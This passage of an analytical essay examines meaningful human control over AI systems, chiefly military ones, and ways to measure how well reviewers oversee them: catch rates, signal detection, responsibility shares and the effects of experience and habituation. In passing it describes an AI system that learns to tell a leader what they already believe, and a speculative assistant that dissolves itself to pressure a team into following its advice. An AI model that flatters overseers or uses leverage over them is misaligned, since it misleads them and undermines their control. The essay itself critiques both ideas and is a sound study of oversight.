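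Mutual adaptation can also go wrong while both sides seem to improve. If engineers treat the leader's approval as a sign that the system's advice is good, the system will learn to give advice that matches what the leader already believes, and the two will agree more often without being right more often. Stadelmann and colleagues also speculate that a team would take its assistant's ethical advice more seriously if the assistant might dissolve itself after the team ignored it too often. That would be a poor way to protect human control, because it would punish people for rejecting advice.

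Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, put the idea into equations. Their model follows six quantities over time: the person's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared awareness of the situation, the person's trust, the person's mental workload, and the authority delegated to the AI. The rate at which authority changes is

k₁ × trust + k₂ × shared awareness − k₃ × uncertainty,

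where the three constants set how much each factor matters.

Maathuis and Cools applied the model to an imaginary cyberattack on a coastal city's air defences. The attack might also cut off hospitals, and planners have an hour to judge whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate. With constants of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25, and starting values of 0.40 for trust, 0.25 for shared awareness and 0.35 for uncertainty, the formula gives 0.18, so authority begins to rise. For half an hour the person and the AI learn from each other and trust grows. Then the high uncertainty causes trust to collapse, and the person takes back authority faster than the planned checks can adjust. The proportionality score is positive for only 44 percent of the hour, so the planners have to delay, change or abandon the attack.

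The simulation involved no real planners, so it shows only what follows from the chosen equations and numbers. At least one equation looks doubtful. It subtracts the share of work still done by hand from the growth in workload, so delegating more to the AI makes the workload grow faster, whereas Maathuis and Cools describe delegation as a relief. They also cite an experiment with people, in which structured co-learning with a search-and-rescue robot helped participants understand their partner but did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

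### Influence, control and blame

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that Bode describes influence, not control. A weather forecast changes what a pilot does, but we would not say that the pilot shares control of the aircraft with it.

The objection is stronger because "agency" has two meanings. In actor-network theory, anything that takes part in a process can be an actant, including a speed bump or a targeting program. Bode's own definitions of human agency require much more, including an understanding of the context and choices based on reasons. A program may have agency in the first sense but not the second. A more modest claim holds up: people and software share the work that leads to a decision, and how they share it increases or reduces the person's own capacity to decide.

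That still matters for control, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require people's way of deciding to be their own. If the analyst with the coloured dots learned from the program what counts as suspicious, the analyst's constant agreement with the program is poor evidence of control over it. This is less likely to happen to the pilot, who soon sees whether the forecast was right, than to an analyst, who may never find out whether a vehicle was hostile. Influence is therefore most likely to undermine control where people get little independent feedback.

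Interaction can strengthen or weaken people's control, but the sceptic is right that it is not another place where control could lie. A crew and a machine can work together for years without anyone controlling what they do.

A more practical worry about blame is that if a commander can say a decision arose between the staff and the software, it may sound as though nobody made it. Legal accountability requires people who can be held responsible, and Bode accepts that distributed agency makes existing concerns about responsibility gaps more serious. Bode also warns of the opposite injustice, the "moral crumple zone", in which a person is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over.

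Bode answers that one can recognise distributed agency and still demand high-quality human agency. People must remain able to exercise it, and someone has to make sure that they can. Bode wants states to specify what each person involved should achieve, such as catching errors or slowing a decision down, and to assign these goals to specific people throughout a system's life. *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)* (Bode, 2026), written as notes for a UN meeting, describes human agency as an under-recognised dimension of human judgement and control, so Bode is adding agency to the idea of control rather than replacing it.

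This is a reasonable answer, because explaining how a decision came about is different from excusing it. Poor lighting can contribute to a car crash without the lamps being responsible for it, and investigators may ask who was supposed to maintain them. Similarly, an army could make an officer responsible for checking whether analysts' judgement is drifting towards the software's. The answer helps less with harm that has already happened if the drift was gradual and nobody had the job of looking for it.

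Bode's remedy also resembles distributed control. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (2025) says that human agency has to be built into every stage of a system's life, from before development to the review after use. Trabucco could agree with most of that. The two views differ mainly in what they predict when designers, commanders and operators all leave their decisions unchanged.

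An army could test whether working with a program that ranks targets changes analysts' judgment by comparing two similar groups who do the same work for six months, one with the program and one without. The program, the orders and the training would stay the same. Before and after the six months, both groups would judge the same kinds of old cases without seeing the program's ranking. Suppose each group at first agrees with the program on 60 cases in 100. If the group that used it later agrees on 75 and the other still on 60, working with the program has changed how its users judge, although nobody decided to change the program, the orders or the training. If both groups stay at 60, or both rise to 75, the test gives no sign that working with the program had an effect.

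A defender of distributed control could still blame the drift on a commander who failed to prevent it. But the commander would have learned to look for drift from Bode's view, since a list of who decided what would show no change. The history of air defence cannot settle the matter, because the machines, rules and training all changed over the same decades.

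## How can the quality of a person's control be measured?

Counting how often people agree with a program can show that their judgement has drifted towards it, but not whether they control it well. A good reviewer agrees when the program is right and stops it when it is wrong. The plainest measures are therefore two rates and a time:

- The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that the person stops.
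- The false-stop rate is the share of its correct actions that the person wrongly stops.
- The response time is how long the person takes to step in, since a stop that comes after the harm is useless.

### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose a customs program looks at 1,000 parcels and recommends opening 500 and letting the other 500 through. Fifty of the recommendations are wrong. A reviewer can approve or stop each recommendation. If the reviewer stops it, customs does the opposite. Anna and Ben each review all 1,000 recommendations, approving 940 and stopping 60.

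| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 94% | 94% |
| Errors stopped, out of 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Correct recommendations stopped, out of 950 | 15 | 55 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| False-stop rate | 1.6% | 5.8% |
| Parcels handled wrongly in the end | 20 | 100 |

Ben is worse than no reviewer at all, because the program alone would have handled only 50 parcels wrongly. Judged by approval rates alone, he would look as good as Anna. Overall accuracy is not much more informative when errors are rare, since someone who approved everything unread would be right 95 percent of the time.

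Anna also needs time to get these results. At three minutes per parcel, the job takes her 50 hours, and she might catch far fewer errors if she had to finish in ten hours.

The rates also give every error equal weight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. If the five errors Anna missed let explosives through, and those were the five Ben caught, Ben may have prevented more harm than Anna.

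Neither rate means much without the other, since a reviewer who stopped everything would have a perfect catch rate. Signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to the oversight of AI, combines them. It separates a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell errors from correct recommendations, from their criterion, which is how much evidence of a problem they need before they stop something. In the simplest version, sensitivity is

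d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-stop rate),

where z turns a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A reviewer who guesses scores zero. Anna scores about 3.4 and Ben about 0.3. If Ben's manager told him to be stricter until he caught 90 percent of the errors, and his sensitivity stayed the same, he would also stop about 800 of the 950 correct recommendations. Ben needs training or better information, and a warning to be more careful would only move his criterion.

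A reviewer who catches almost every error may also reject most correct work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some with planted errors. They varied how thoroughly the recommending assistant claimed to have checked its own work. The reviewers caught almost every error throughout, but as the claims grew more detailed, one reviewer went from rejecting 58 percent of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96 percent. The two most advanced models barely changed. People may well react differently to such claims, but measuring both how many errors they catch and how many correct recommendations they reject would show it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that people's overall performance can also conceal different patterns of error, and that expertise does not protect them from this.

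A low catch rate may mean that Ben can't recognise contraband, or that he recognises it and then changes his mind when he sees the recommendation. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) separates these causes by recording a person's judgement before and after the advice. If Ben alone would have judged 30 of the 50 parcels the program misjudged correctly, but got only 5 right after seeing the advice, the advice led him to get 25 more wrong. The test also has to include good advice, because a person who ignored the program completely would avoid its mistakes but gain nothing when it was right.

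All these measures require someone to know which recommendations were wrong. Customs could open all 1,000 parcels afterwards to find out. An army often can't check its attacks this way, so it may have to rely on exercises in which the organisers know the answer.

An operator can intervene correctly by luck. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, discuss a robot that hands morally sensitive decisions to its operator and makes the others itself. The operator scores a hit by taking back a moral decision that the robot had wrongly kept. With help from five experts in a focus group, they conclude that such results can be used to check for control, but that how much control the operator had depends on the reasons behind the results. They therefore propose interviewing operators after a simulation as well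 as scoring them.

Verhagen and colleagues also suggest that false alarms, in which the operator takes over a decision that was not morally sensitive, are less of a problem. That seems right for any single decision, but many needless takeovers would add to the operator's load, and they warn that an overloaded operator may miss moral decisions.

### How much of the outcome depends on the person?

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure something else: how much a person adds to what the machine has already determined. They use entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If something has two possible outcomes, with probabilities p and 1 − p, its entropy is

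H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Where the person has the last word, their share of responsibility for the outcome is

share = H(X|Y) / H(X).

Here X is the person's choice and Y is the machine's recommendation. H(X) is the uncertainty about the choice before anyone knows the recommendation, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once they know it. When the machine can also act, Douer and Meyer replace X with the system's final action and Y with everything the machine has sensed, inferred and selected.

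Anna's share takes three steps to work out, assuming that her 60 stops fall equally on the two kinds of recommendation:

1. Customs ends up opening half of the parcels. A colleague who has not seen the recommendation for a parcel can only guess what will happen to it, so H(X) is 1 bit.
2. Once the colleague sees the recommendation, there is a 94 percent chance that Anna will follow it. The entropy of a 94-to-6 split is about 0.33 bits, so this is H(X|Y).
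3. Anna's share is 0.33 divided by 1, or 33 percent.

The measure works well for nominal control. If an operator presses the fire button whenever a computer prompts them to, the prompt fully determines what they do, so their share is zero.

Douer and Meyer also calculated the share for an ideal operator, who has the final say over a weapon's attacks and knows exactly how well the weapon recognises targets. When the weapon's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, the operator's share falls below 20 percent, and at more than three times it is close to zero. The model leaves out time, so its results are the same whether the operator is in the loop or on the loop. That is a large omission in practice, because the two arrangements differ in what happens when the operator hesitates.

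Oddly, the formula gives a share of 100 percent to an operator who ignores the parcels and tosses a coin each time. Knowing the recommendation doesn't help a colleague predict this operator's choice, so H(X|Y) equals H(X). On average, the operator stops 25 of the 50 wrong recommendations and 475 of the 950 correct ones. Ben's case is less extreme, but if he also stops the same proportion of wrong and correct recommendations, his share is 33 percent, the same as Anna's.

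This is a defensible measure of causal responsibility, since the coin-tosser does decide what happens to the parcels and deserves the blame for the bad results. But the measure cannot show whether a system meets the tracking condition, because the formula has no term for reasons, or even for right answers.

A low share does not prove poor control, either. Suppose the program makes no errors for a month. A reviewer who inspects every parcel and one who approves everything without reading it will both follow every recommendation and score zero, but only the first would have caught an error if there had been one. Their scores are the same because the formula uses only the choices people made, and control depends partly on what they would have done in other cases.

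The ideal operator in the theory would never decide by tossing a coin, but real people don't always use a machine well. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer asked 60 students to judge from the length of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective. A classification system helped them by showing a red or green signal. The experimenters controlled how well students could tell good items from defective ones by changing how much their lengths overlapped.

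In most conditions the students' shares were close to the theoretical ones. The exception was students with a low sensitivity of 1 who had an accurate system with a sensitivity of 2.3. Their share should have been 12 percent but was 46 percent, because they overestimated their own ability. Their larger contribution made the outcome worse. They and the system together had a sensitivity of 2.0, and they would have reached 2.3 by always following the system's signal.

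The task was simple and gave immediate feedback, and most of the students were engineering undergraduates, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The share is an average over many decisions, so it cannot show who was responsible for a particular accident. The formula also assumes that the person and the machine stay the same. For an operator who is learning or getting tired, Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the share repeatedly. If it fell over several months, the reason would still be unclear, because the operator may have stopped paying attention or may have learned that the machine is usually right.

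### Feeling in control

Asking operators how much control they have is easier than planting errors or calculating entropies. Across the groups in Douer and Meyer's study, students' ratings of their own contribution closely followed the measured shares. But the ratings depended more on how good the students thought the system was than on what they had contributed. Operators who think highly of a system could therefore feel less responsible than they are.

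*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared drivers' feelings with their behaviour in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The 24 drivers were students and researchers at the university, aged 23 to 36. They wore virtual-reality headsets and drove 1.4 kilometres of country road, overtaking slower traffic while other vehicles came towards them. The car kept to 50 km/h, so the drivers only had to steer.

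Each driver made one trip without automation and four with each of two kinds of assistance. In shared control, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel continuously. In traded control, the automation steered until the driver pushed hard enough, then stopped steering completely. It began to resume steering once the driver had relaxed for more than a second.

On every automated trip, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit them if the driver had not intervened. The drivers knew that the system could miss objects, but not when it would.

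After each trip, the drivers rated several statements from 1 to 10. The statements drew on three of the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed:

- For compatible representations, drivers rated whether the car understood their intentions, whether they understood the car, and whether the two worked together.
- For ability and authority, they rated whether they had sufficient control.
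- For awareness of moral responsibility, they rated whether they felt responsible for the driving.

No question covered the remaining property, the moral limits on where and how the system should operate, because these limits were the same for both kinds of assistance.

George and colleagues had predicted 15 relationships between the ratings and the drivers' behaviour, and the data confirmed one. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (β = −0.34, p = 0.001). The car had no understanding of any driver, because it followed a recorded path and did not adapt. George and colleagues point out that careful tuning of the steering could still make drivers feel understood.

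Contrary to the prediction, drivers who took longer to react to the failure tended to feel more in control (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). Perhaps confident drivers were less alert, or perhaps a late reaction needs a bigger turn of the wheel, which makes drivers feel more in charge. The result could also be due to chance. If none of the 15 relationships were real and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one result this strong would still be about one in five. The result for steering conflict is much less likely to be due to chance.

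Drivers did better on several measures of behaviour with shared control. They reacted faster, used less peak force and kept a longer time to collision. They also seemed to feel more in control, but George and colleagues had made no prediction about this and leave it for later studies to check.

The drivers' comments help explain the ratings. Drivers felt more in control when they could override the car easily and always had access to the steering wheel, and less in control when the wheel resisted them or they had to readjust after an abrupt takeover. One driver felt less responsible when shared control seemed to force the car into certain moves, and another felt less responsible when traded control left them with nothing to do. But one driver felt more responsible because the system was new and did not seem trustworthy.

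George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as general findings about drivers. The group was small and similar in age and background, driving in a simulator is less frightening than driving on a road, and single questions cannot cover ideas as complex as control or responsibility. About 14 minutes of driving also can't show how people change over days of use. Above all, they say that feeling in control does not prove that a driver is in control.

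People's feeling of control can differ from their actual control because they infer it from clues such as effort, timing and whether the result matches what they wanted. *Rethinking personhood and agency* describes the feeling as constructed and fallible, so people may feel in control when they are not, or not feel in control when they play a central part. For example, if a car's steering wheel is disconnected but turns with the car, the driver may believe they are steering as long as the car goes where they want. Conversely, a commander who sets a weapon's search area in the morning may feel like a spectator in the afternoon, even though that decision still determines what the weapon can hit.

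The feeling of control is still worth measuring, because people who feel like spectators may be less willing to intervene or accept responsibility. But a high rating of that feeling should never replace a test of whether the person can change the outcome.

### Control that an operator's score leaves out

Almost all these measures describe one person at the controls, although designers, commanders and regulators may have more influence over what happens. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight of patterns over time and from compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one patient's AI-written report, a developer might notice that the program is getting worse and retrain it, and a compliance officer might order the retraining. The share of errors the radiologist catches would measure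 only the real-time oversight.

An operator's score can even fall because other people have improved the system. Suppose the designers of the customs program remove its 40 most obvious errors. Anna then catches 7 of the remaining 10. Her catch rate has fallen from 90 to 70 percent, but 3 errors get past her instead of 5. To see the improvement, customs would have to count the errors that get through the whole process.

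Douer and Meyer's formula has a similar limitation, because it counts whatever designers built into the machine as the machine's contribution. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends the measurement of causal responsibility from individuals to groups. But it concerns interactions in space, such as those between road users, so it does not account for a designer who made a choice two years earlier.

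One way to measure a designer's influence is to change a single design decision and keep everything else the same. Douer and Meyer did this in a second experiment, though they were studying the operators. Thirty students with low sensitivity used two systems that were equally good at telling defective items from intact ones. The first used the threshold that suited the students' task. The second used a threshold so cautious that the system showed red for 80 percent of the items, only about half of which were defective. The students' share was 43 percent with the first system and 85 percent with the second. Their ability and instructions had not changed, so the difference came from the threshold, which designers would choose in a real system.

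An army could test a commander's decisions in a similar way. In a simulation, the same operators could supervise the same weapon in a small search area and then in a large one, with the same share of civilian vehicles in each. If they stopped 9 out of 10 wrongful attacks in the small area but only 5 out of 10 in the large one, the difference would measure how much control the commander exercises by drawing the area's boundary.

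## What does an operator learn from experience, and how does it help control?

Two operators supervising the same weapon in the same area under the same rules probably won't control it equally well if one has used it for a year and the other is new to it. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2024) argues that meaningful human control is a matter of degree. The degree can vary with the competence of the people and machines available.

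### What familiarity consists of

Suppose Anna, the customs reviewer who stopped 45 of a program's 50 errors, has worked with the program for a year. She has a mental model of it, a working idea of what it will do and when it will fail. She has never seen its code, but she expects it to flag small, heavy parcels from new senders. If it lets one through, she is surprised and looks again, while a newcomer would notice nothing odd.

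She also knows where the program fails. Suppose it often misreads X-ray images of parcels that contain foil. Out of 1,000 parcels, 100 contain foil, and the program is wrong about 40 of those. It is wrong about only 10 of the other 900.

This gives her a sense of when to step in, which matters because she can't check everything. At three minutes per parcel, she can check 100 in five hours. If she picks the ones with foil, she will look at 40 of the 50 errors. A newcomer who picks 100 parcels at random will look at about five of the errors.

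Finally, she has calibrated trust, meaning she relies on the program as much as its reliability in each case warrants. The program is right 95 percent of the time overall, but 99 percent on ordinary parcels and only 60 percent on those with foil. Someone who knew only the average would trust it slightly too little on ordinary parcels and far too much on those with foil, which matter most.

Operators can trust a machine too much, which is automation bias, or too little, which is algorithm aversion. In the second case, people reject a machine's advice even when there is evidence that it does better than they do. More trust therefore does not necessarily mean better control. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists a user's experience and familiarity with a technology among the factors that influence automation bias.

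Anna could learn all this only because customs opens parcels and she hears what was inside.

### Where experience enters the decision to use a weapon

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) helps to show which parts of control this knowledge can improve. Kwik, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, looked for common ground in what governments, campaigners and academics said between 2013 and 2021 about the requirements of meaningful human control. Kwik arrived at five elements that build on one another. They centre on the "deployer", usually the commander who decides to use the weapon. The last column of the table below adds what experience might contribute to each element.

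| Element | What it requires | What experience can add |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Understanding the weapon, the surroundings and how each affects the other | Knowledge of how the weapon behaves in rain, in clutter or under jamming |
| Choice of weapon | Deciding whether to use it at all | Memory of the jobs it did badly |
| Control of context | Limiting its targets, area and time, or keeping a live link to it | A better idea of where the limits should be and when to intervene |
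| Predictability | Foreseeing the likely effects | More accurate forecasts, at least in familiar conditions |
| Accountability | Answering for the result | Knowledge that makes blame fair |

The first three elements are things a commander does, and Kwik treats the other two as their results. Commanders who understand a weapon and have limited its use can foresee roughly what it will do. If they could foresee a bad result and used the weapon anyway, it is fair to hold them accountable for it. Kwik offers this as a solution to the responsibility gap. Experience strengthens it, because a commander whose unit has twice seen a weapon mistake tractors for tanks can't claim that a third such mistake was unforeseeable.

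But the operator is usually the one who sees the tractors. Kwik therefore includes a review after each use to inform the next decision. If operators don't report what they saw, or nobody reads their reports, the commander will choose as if the unit had no experience.

To act on a sense of when to step in, the operator also needs a live link to the weapon. Kwik found that sources disagree about whether control requires such a link. Without one, the operator's feel for the weapon can help only by influencing the limits that the commander sets before launch.

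Tighter limits can make up for poor understanding. Kwik cites Mark Roorda's example of a commander who struggles to understand a very advanced AI and so restricts its use more. By the same logic, a commander who knows a weapon well has a reason to loosen the limits, which can cancel out the benefit of experience. Kwik notes that failures become more likely the longer a weapon runs. Suppose a weapon has a 1 percent chance per hour of attacking something it shouldn't, and an experienced operator can stop half of those attacks. On one-hour missions, experience cuts the risk from 1 to 0.5 percent. If the commander responds to the operator's skill by extending missions to four hours, the risk per mission rises to about 2 percent.

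Experience also cannot replace current information. Kwik lists three reasons why a person who formally supervises a weapon may not really control it: they don't understand the system, they trust it too much, or they don't know enough about what is happening around it. Practice improves their understanding and may reduce or worsen their excess trust, but they still need a working sensor or a recent report to know what is happening around the weapon.

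### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the most detailed figures on how supervision changes with experience. It analyses how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the agent asks its user to approve each action, but the user can switch to full automatic approval. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40 percent.

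That may not be a loss of control, because interruptions also rose with experience. Anthropic found that users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in around 9 percent. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

Anthropic attributes both increases to a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens (in the loop), so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong or needs redirecting (on the loop). Anthropic concludes that experienced users are not necessarily giving up oversight, and it advises against rules that would make people approve every action.

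If this is right, experienced users act much like Anna, who saves her attention for the parcels with foil. This interpretation is plausible, but the figures also fit less reassuring ones.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching an error. Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 percent, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had already got enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. The study has no count of the errors that users missed, so nobody can use it to calculate the share of errors that users catch.

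Experienced users may also give the agent more to do in each turn. In Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a novice's prompt typically led to about 5 actions and an expert's to about 12. The study rated people's expertise in the task, not their time with the agent. But if the number of actions per turn grew by as much between new and experienced users, the rate of interruptions would have fallen from 1 in 100 actions to about 1 in 130.

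The two averages may also describe different people, so the users who stopped approving each action may also have stopped watching. For example, if 40 percent of experienced users' turns ran on automatic approval and were never interrupted, and users interrupted 15 percent of the remaining turns, the overall interruption rate would still be 9 percent.

The people who stay may differ from those who leave. Suppose half of all new users interrupt in 9 percent of turns and the other half in 1 percent, for an average of 5 percent. If the second half stops using the product, the average rises to 9 percent without anyone changing their behaviour. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day, which few users are likely to do.

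Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that everyone starts with manual approval, so some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people adjusting the settings to their taste. Anthropic's interpretation deserves more caution than its counts, because the company sells the agent and a rule requiring approval of every action would make its product less convenient. The counts are good evidence that experienced users supervise differently, but they do not show that they have better control.

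Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent may have needed less help. Good results can come with more interventions or with fewer, so the number of interventions is a poor measure of control.

Software is also unusually well suited to this style of supervision. Programmers can test code before they release it, and a user who interrupts ten minutes late can often undo the damage. Anthropic classified only 0.8 percent of the actions on its public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, as irreversible. An operator who interrupts an air strike too late can't undo it, so the habits of experienced programmers are weak evidence for supervising weapons this way.

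### Knowing the task as well as the tool

An operator can know a system well but know little about the task it is doing. In the later study, Anthropic examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had its model rate how expert each user seemed at the task. An accountant who has never programmed in Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice when it breaks one.

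The difference was clearest in sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests. Of these, 4 percent of novices' sessions still ended in success confirmed in the transcript, compared with 15 percent of experts' sessions. Novices gave up without any code in 19 percent of troubled sessions, and everyone else in 5 to 7 percent. Across all sessions, most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit.

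These results are relevant to control because recovering from trouble is a large part of it. But the ratings are partly circular, because the model treated a user correcting the agent more than the agent corrected the user as one sign of expertise. People who steered the agent well were therefore more likely to be rated as experts. Anthropic also could not see what happened to the work afterwards.

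For someone operating a weapon, the equivalent of the accountant's knowledge is knowing the ground, the enemy and the civilians who live there. An operator with hundreds of hours on a drone who moves to a new country still knows the drone, but much of their other knowledge no longer applies.

### What a clean record leaves open

Some failures are too rare for one person to learn about. If a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

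(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 100 uses without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be about 3 percent, and after 300 uses, about 1 percent. The true rate may be lower, but a system that failed that often would still produce such a clean record about one time in twenty.

Even the users with 750 sessions could rule out only failure rates above about 0.4 percent, or 1 in 250. Suppose that in 1 session out of 1,000, a coding agent deletes something its user can't recover. Almost half of the users with 750 sessions would never have seen this happen, though they could reasonably consider themselves experienced. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 sessions without a failure, or more than 16 years at five sessions a day.

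The calculation also generously assumes that the operator notices every failure and that conditions stay the same. If half of the failures go unnoticed, 100 uses with no noticed failures are compatible with a failure rate of about 6 percent. The operator may also have to start the count again in a new setting or after a software update.

An operator who calls off an attack often never finds out whether the target was lawful, so they learn little from having stopped the system. Experience therefore doesn't correct an operator who is too cautious, because each needless stop looks as if it prevented an unlawful attack.

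Operators can have very few chances to learn from using a weapon. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot crews had only eleven engagements between them. Most of what a crew knew about how the system behaved in combat must have come from training and other people's accounts.

An organisation can learn more than an individual by pooling records. If 100 crews each use the same system 300 times without a failure, their combined record of 30,000 uses lowers the limit from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. This works only if the crews notice and report their failures and someone compares the reports. Staged failures, as in the co-learning labs, can help too.

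### What studies of soldiers have measured

Few studies have measured what military operators learn by using a system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the evidence on how militaries actually interact with AI as limited, and *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) found little systematic evidence even about soldiers' attitudes. Most existing work measures education, general knowledge of AI or opinions instead.

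Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

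In the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this information made almost no difference to civilians. This is how people with calibrated trust should behave. But cadets were not noticeably better than civilians at accepting correct advice, which both groups rejected in roughly 44 percent of trials.

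The study is less informative about experience, because none of the cadets had worked with this adviser before. They were also better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice rounds, while the civilians scored 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The groups still differed in how often they followed wrong advice after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, and knowledge of AI predicted nothing by itself. West Point may teach people to be careful, or it may admit people who already are. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military today but suggests what training could achieve.

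In an earlier experiment with the same task, Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) looked more directly at AI experience, testing 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after the AI's advice. That chance peaked at 25 percent for people with moderate experience and fell to 18 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate it, while those who know more rely on it about as much as they should.

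The first part of that explanation fits the curve well. The second is less certain because the curve counts changes towards right and wrong answers together, so it doesn't show whether people changed their minds at the right times. The study's measure of experience also included things like programming and recognising AI in everyday apps. The study compared different people at a single point in time, so it can't show what happens to one person over a year with one system.

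Surveys of officers are even further removed from actual use. In October 2023, Lushenko presented officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges with imaginary AI systems whose features varied. The officers trusted a system more if it was precise, served a non-lethal purpose, left people some control and was under international oversight. Rank made little difference. Galliott and Wyatt found that junior officers cared more about transparent, reliable decision-making and being able to monitor an autonomous weapon than about how easy it was to use. Officers seem to want the features that would help them form a good mental model of a system. But nobody can tell from these answers whether the officers' trust is calibrated, because an imaginary system has no actual reliability to compare it with.

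A dispute about drones shows why it matters whether operators have actually used a system. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed people who direct air strikes from the ground and reported that respondents saw drones as riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft. One reply in War on the Rocks, a national security website, objected that Macdonald and Schneider had not said how many respondents had ever called in a strike from a drone. Another reply there suggested that the survey might already be out of date, because drone crews had earned respect during the fight for Raqqa. The drones had human pilots, so the survey did not measure trust in AI, but both objections would apply equally to a survey that did.

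*Make Automation G.R.E.A.T (Again)*, a paper about French fighter pilots, calls for studies with real operators, real tools and real consequences. The US Air Force's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a planned four-year project of this kind. It would follow how operational pilots' trust develops in Auto-GCAS, a system that automatically pulls a fighter up when it is about to hit the ground. Following trust over time is a much better way to study experience than a single survey. But because Auto-GCAS acts only when a crash is close, most pilots will learn how rarely it disturbs them long before they learn how well it works in an emergency.

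## When does familiarity weaken control?

A pilot who learns that a system almost never causes trouble may also stop watching it. Operators often approve more of what a machine does as they get used to it, and three different causes can produce the same rise in approvals:

- Justified trust: the operator has learned that the system is usually right, and in which cases.
- Automation bias: the operator considers the case but gives the machine's answer more weight than it deserves.
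- Habituation: the operator has seen so many harmless requests that they no longer really look at them.

### The same approvals with different catch rates

Suppose a new customs reviewer checks 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong. The reviewer stops 40 of the wrong ones and 60 of the correct ones, and so approves 90 percent. A year later, with the same program and the same kinds of parcels, the reviewer approves 95 percent. The table gives invented but typical results for each cause. Sensitivity is again d′, which measures how well a reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones.

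| | Errors stopped, out of 50 | Correct ones stopped, out of 950 | Catch rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reviewer | 40 | 60 | 80% | 2.4 |
| A year later, with justified trust | 40 | 10 | 80% | 3.1 |
| A year later, with automation bias | 31 | 19 | 62% | 2.4 |
| A year later, with habituation | 20 | 30 | 40% | 1.6 |

A reviewer with justified trust has learned which correct recommendations merely look odd, and approves them. A reviewer with automation bias can tell errors from correct recommendations as well as before, but wants more evidence before contradicting the program. A reviewer who has become habituated approves half of the recommendations unread and treats the rest as before, so they stop half as many incorrect recommendations and half as many correct ones.

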